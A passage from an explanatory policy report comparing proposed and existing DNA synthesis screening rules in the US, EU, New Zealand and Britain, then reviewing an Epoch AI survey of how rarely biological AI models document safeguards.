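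Hovde and colleagues reply that screening costs are too small to have this effect. Free screening tools exist, about four companies already control much of the bulk market because they manufacture at large scale, and smaller firms mostly compete on difficult, expensive products. Officials could also accept simpler paperwork from start-ups that work closely with their customers.

This reply weakens another part of Hovde and colleagues' case. If screening costs very little, a supplier that skips it gains very little, and responsible companies hardly need a law to make their competitors screen too. Both arguments can hold only if the cost is large enough to matter in the cheap bulk market but small for makers of specialised genes. That is plausible, but they offer no figures for either group. Two of the three authors work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Their claim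 that many in the industry want a mandate relies on interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken in favour of one.

Mehta and Hopkins support legislation but take the danger of capture more seriously. They recommend public NIST standards and a larger market in outside screening services, so that small suppliers don't have to build their own systems. They also warn that a mandate without reliable tests could become a compliance exercise with little security value. This objection is strong because nearly all suppliers in an earlier test, including consortium members, filled orders that should have raised concern. A law that merely copied the consortium's current practice would spread that weakness to the whole industry.

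Zakaria and colleagues fear that if governments make the most advanced screening a condition of entry, suppliers in poorer countries may give up on screening altogether. They would require basic checks first and add more over time. An American law might similarly give small suppliers a longer deadline, although malicious buyers could exploit the delay.

Supporters of a mandate also cite a British cost-benefit analysis that found £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening. The benefits come from preventing rare disasters, so the ratio depends heavily on the chance of a disaster and how much screening reduces it. If screening prevented only a quarter as much harm as the analysis assumed, the benefit would fall to about 88p per £1 spent.

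### Bills in Congress and laws abroad

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, on 29 January 2026. Mehta and Hopkins call it the first bipartisan bill to require the private sector to screen. It would cover every provider selling to American customers and set up audits and adversarial tests, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting the bill.

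A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, is before the House of Representatives. On 12 November 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. It wants the merged law to cover resellers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA companies. The Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year and review them every two years. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

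A statute would also be harder to undo than the November 2026 policy, which a future administration could revise.

| Measure | Whom it covers | How officials would enforce it | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthesis policy | Recipients of federal life-science money, and their suppliers | Loss of funding; False Claims Act | Full force in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All providers selling to US customers | Audits and adversarial tests | Awaiting action in November 2026 |
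| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Audits by member states; penalties of up to 5% of global revenue | Proposed in December 2025; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill | DNA providers, including private ones | Official approval of providers; criminal offences | Stalled in early 2026 |
| UK screening guidance | Suppliers and users | None | Published in October 2024 |

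The European proposal comes closest to solving the free-rider problem because it would apply to companies that sell in Europe, whoever funds the research. Suppliers would have to report suspicious transactions, and benchtop machines would need built-in screening. But each member state would enforce the rules itself, so a careless supplier might look for the country with the fewest auditors.

New Zealand put its screening rules into a broader gene technology bill, which stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms. Screening itself doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. A separate bill might have passed more easily, but a small country may not have wanted to spend parliamentary time on one.

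Britain's screening guidance is voluntary. The government commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to survey suppliers and users about how far they have adopted screening since the guidance came out. The survey closed on 30 January 2026, and RAND Europe expected to finish the project by mid-2026. It promised to keep individual answers from the government and said that admitting to little or no screening would have no bad consequences. These assurances should make the answers more honest, but companies that ignore the guidance were probably less likely to reply. Any rise in screening could also reflect American purchasing rules, because a British supplier that sells to American universities has had the same reasons to screen as an American one.

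China and India have large DNA markets but no national screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins suggest that officials in countries with such policies influenced one another through informal contacts, which would explain why New Zealand adopted one before much larger markets did. Until China and India adopt their own, suppliers there that sell only at home will face little pressure from foreign laws or funders.

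### Safeguards on biological AI models

In AI for biology, private companies document safeguards far more often than universities do, even though universities depend much more on grants. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, examined 1,196 models released since about September 2024. The models included programs that design proteins and drugs, programs that predict how pathogens behave, and the leading general language models. Sentinel Bio, the non-profit where Monrad and colleagues work, commissioned the study.

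Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 3.2% of all the models. The rate was 95% for leading general language models and 1.4% for the rest, which is consistent with 21 of 22 leading language models and 17 of the other 1,174 models. Safeguards included filtering harmful outputs, restricting access, and leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Epoch AI did not assess whether these safeguards worked.

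Missing documentation makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. Epoch AI mostly used language models to extract information from scientific papers, and a university group may not mention a safeguard in a short paper about accuracy. Staff checked every reported safeguard by hand, which would remove false reports but not find safeguards that the language models had missed. But even if the true number were five times as high, only about 7% of the other models would have safeguards.

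Universities built most of the biological models, while a few well-funded companies build the leading language models. A graduate student with a protein model has no safety team. But company backing doesn't guarantee safeguards, and a university or non-profit can add them without it. Epoch AI marked 72 models as notable, and about 25 of these had safeguards. If the 72 include all 22 leading language models, only about four of the other 50 had any, although companies developed a much larger share of the notable models than of the full database. The developers of one of these, Evo 2 from the non-profit Arc Institute, assessed its risks and left certain viral sequences out of its training data.

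Open release rules out some safeguards, such as blocking dangerous requests, which a company can do when it runs a language model on its own computers. Of the 21 leading language models with safeguards, 20 filtered requests or outputs while the model was running, compared with one of the 17 other models with safeguards. But open weights alone can't explain why safeguards are so rare, because developers released the weights of only 23% of all the models. Of the roughly 900 biological models without open weights, at most 17, or 2%, had documented safeguards. Many developers published their code or training data instead, which may let others rebuild a model.

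Many developers may see no danger in their models. Nearly half the models design proteins or small molecules, and a program that improves an industrial enzyme may need no safeguard. However, only about 12 of the 1,174 biological models had a documented risk assessment, so if many developers did think their models were safe, few recorded a formal check. Comparing safeguards on models that predict the properties of pathogens with those on enzyme models would show whether developers respond to risk. Epoch AI removed the safeguard details from its public database but will share them with researchers who have a legitimate interest.

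The remaining explanation is that no funder asked for safeguards. Epoch AI did not record who paid for each model or what the grant required, so its count can't test this. The developers of the leading language models adopted safeguards without a research funder, but they faced pressure from customers, journalists and possible regulation, and most university groups face much less of it. A grant condition might therefore make more difference to a university group than to an AI company. Someone could test this by looking up the funders named in each paper and comparing models whose grants required a risk assessment with similar models whose grants did not.

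An American grant condition would still not reach many foreign developers. The United States and China together produced most of the models, and a Chinese laboratory with Chinese funding would have no reason to follow NIH's terms. Some conditions could spread through joint projects, since 249 of the 865 models with known developers involved organisations from more than one country. A safeguard in a popular base model could also reach laboratories that no American funder supports. Developers adapted 253 of the models from an existing one, including 58 from a single family of protein models, ESM-2. But Epoch AI warns that further training can restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out.
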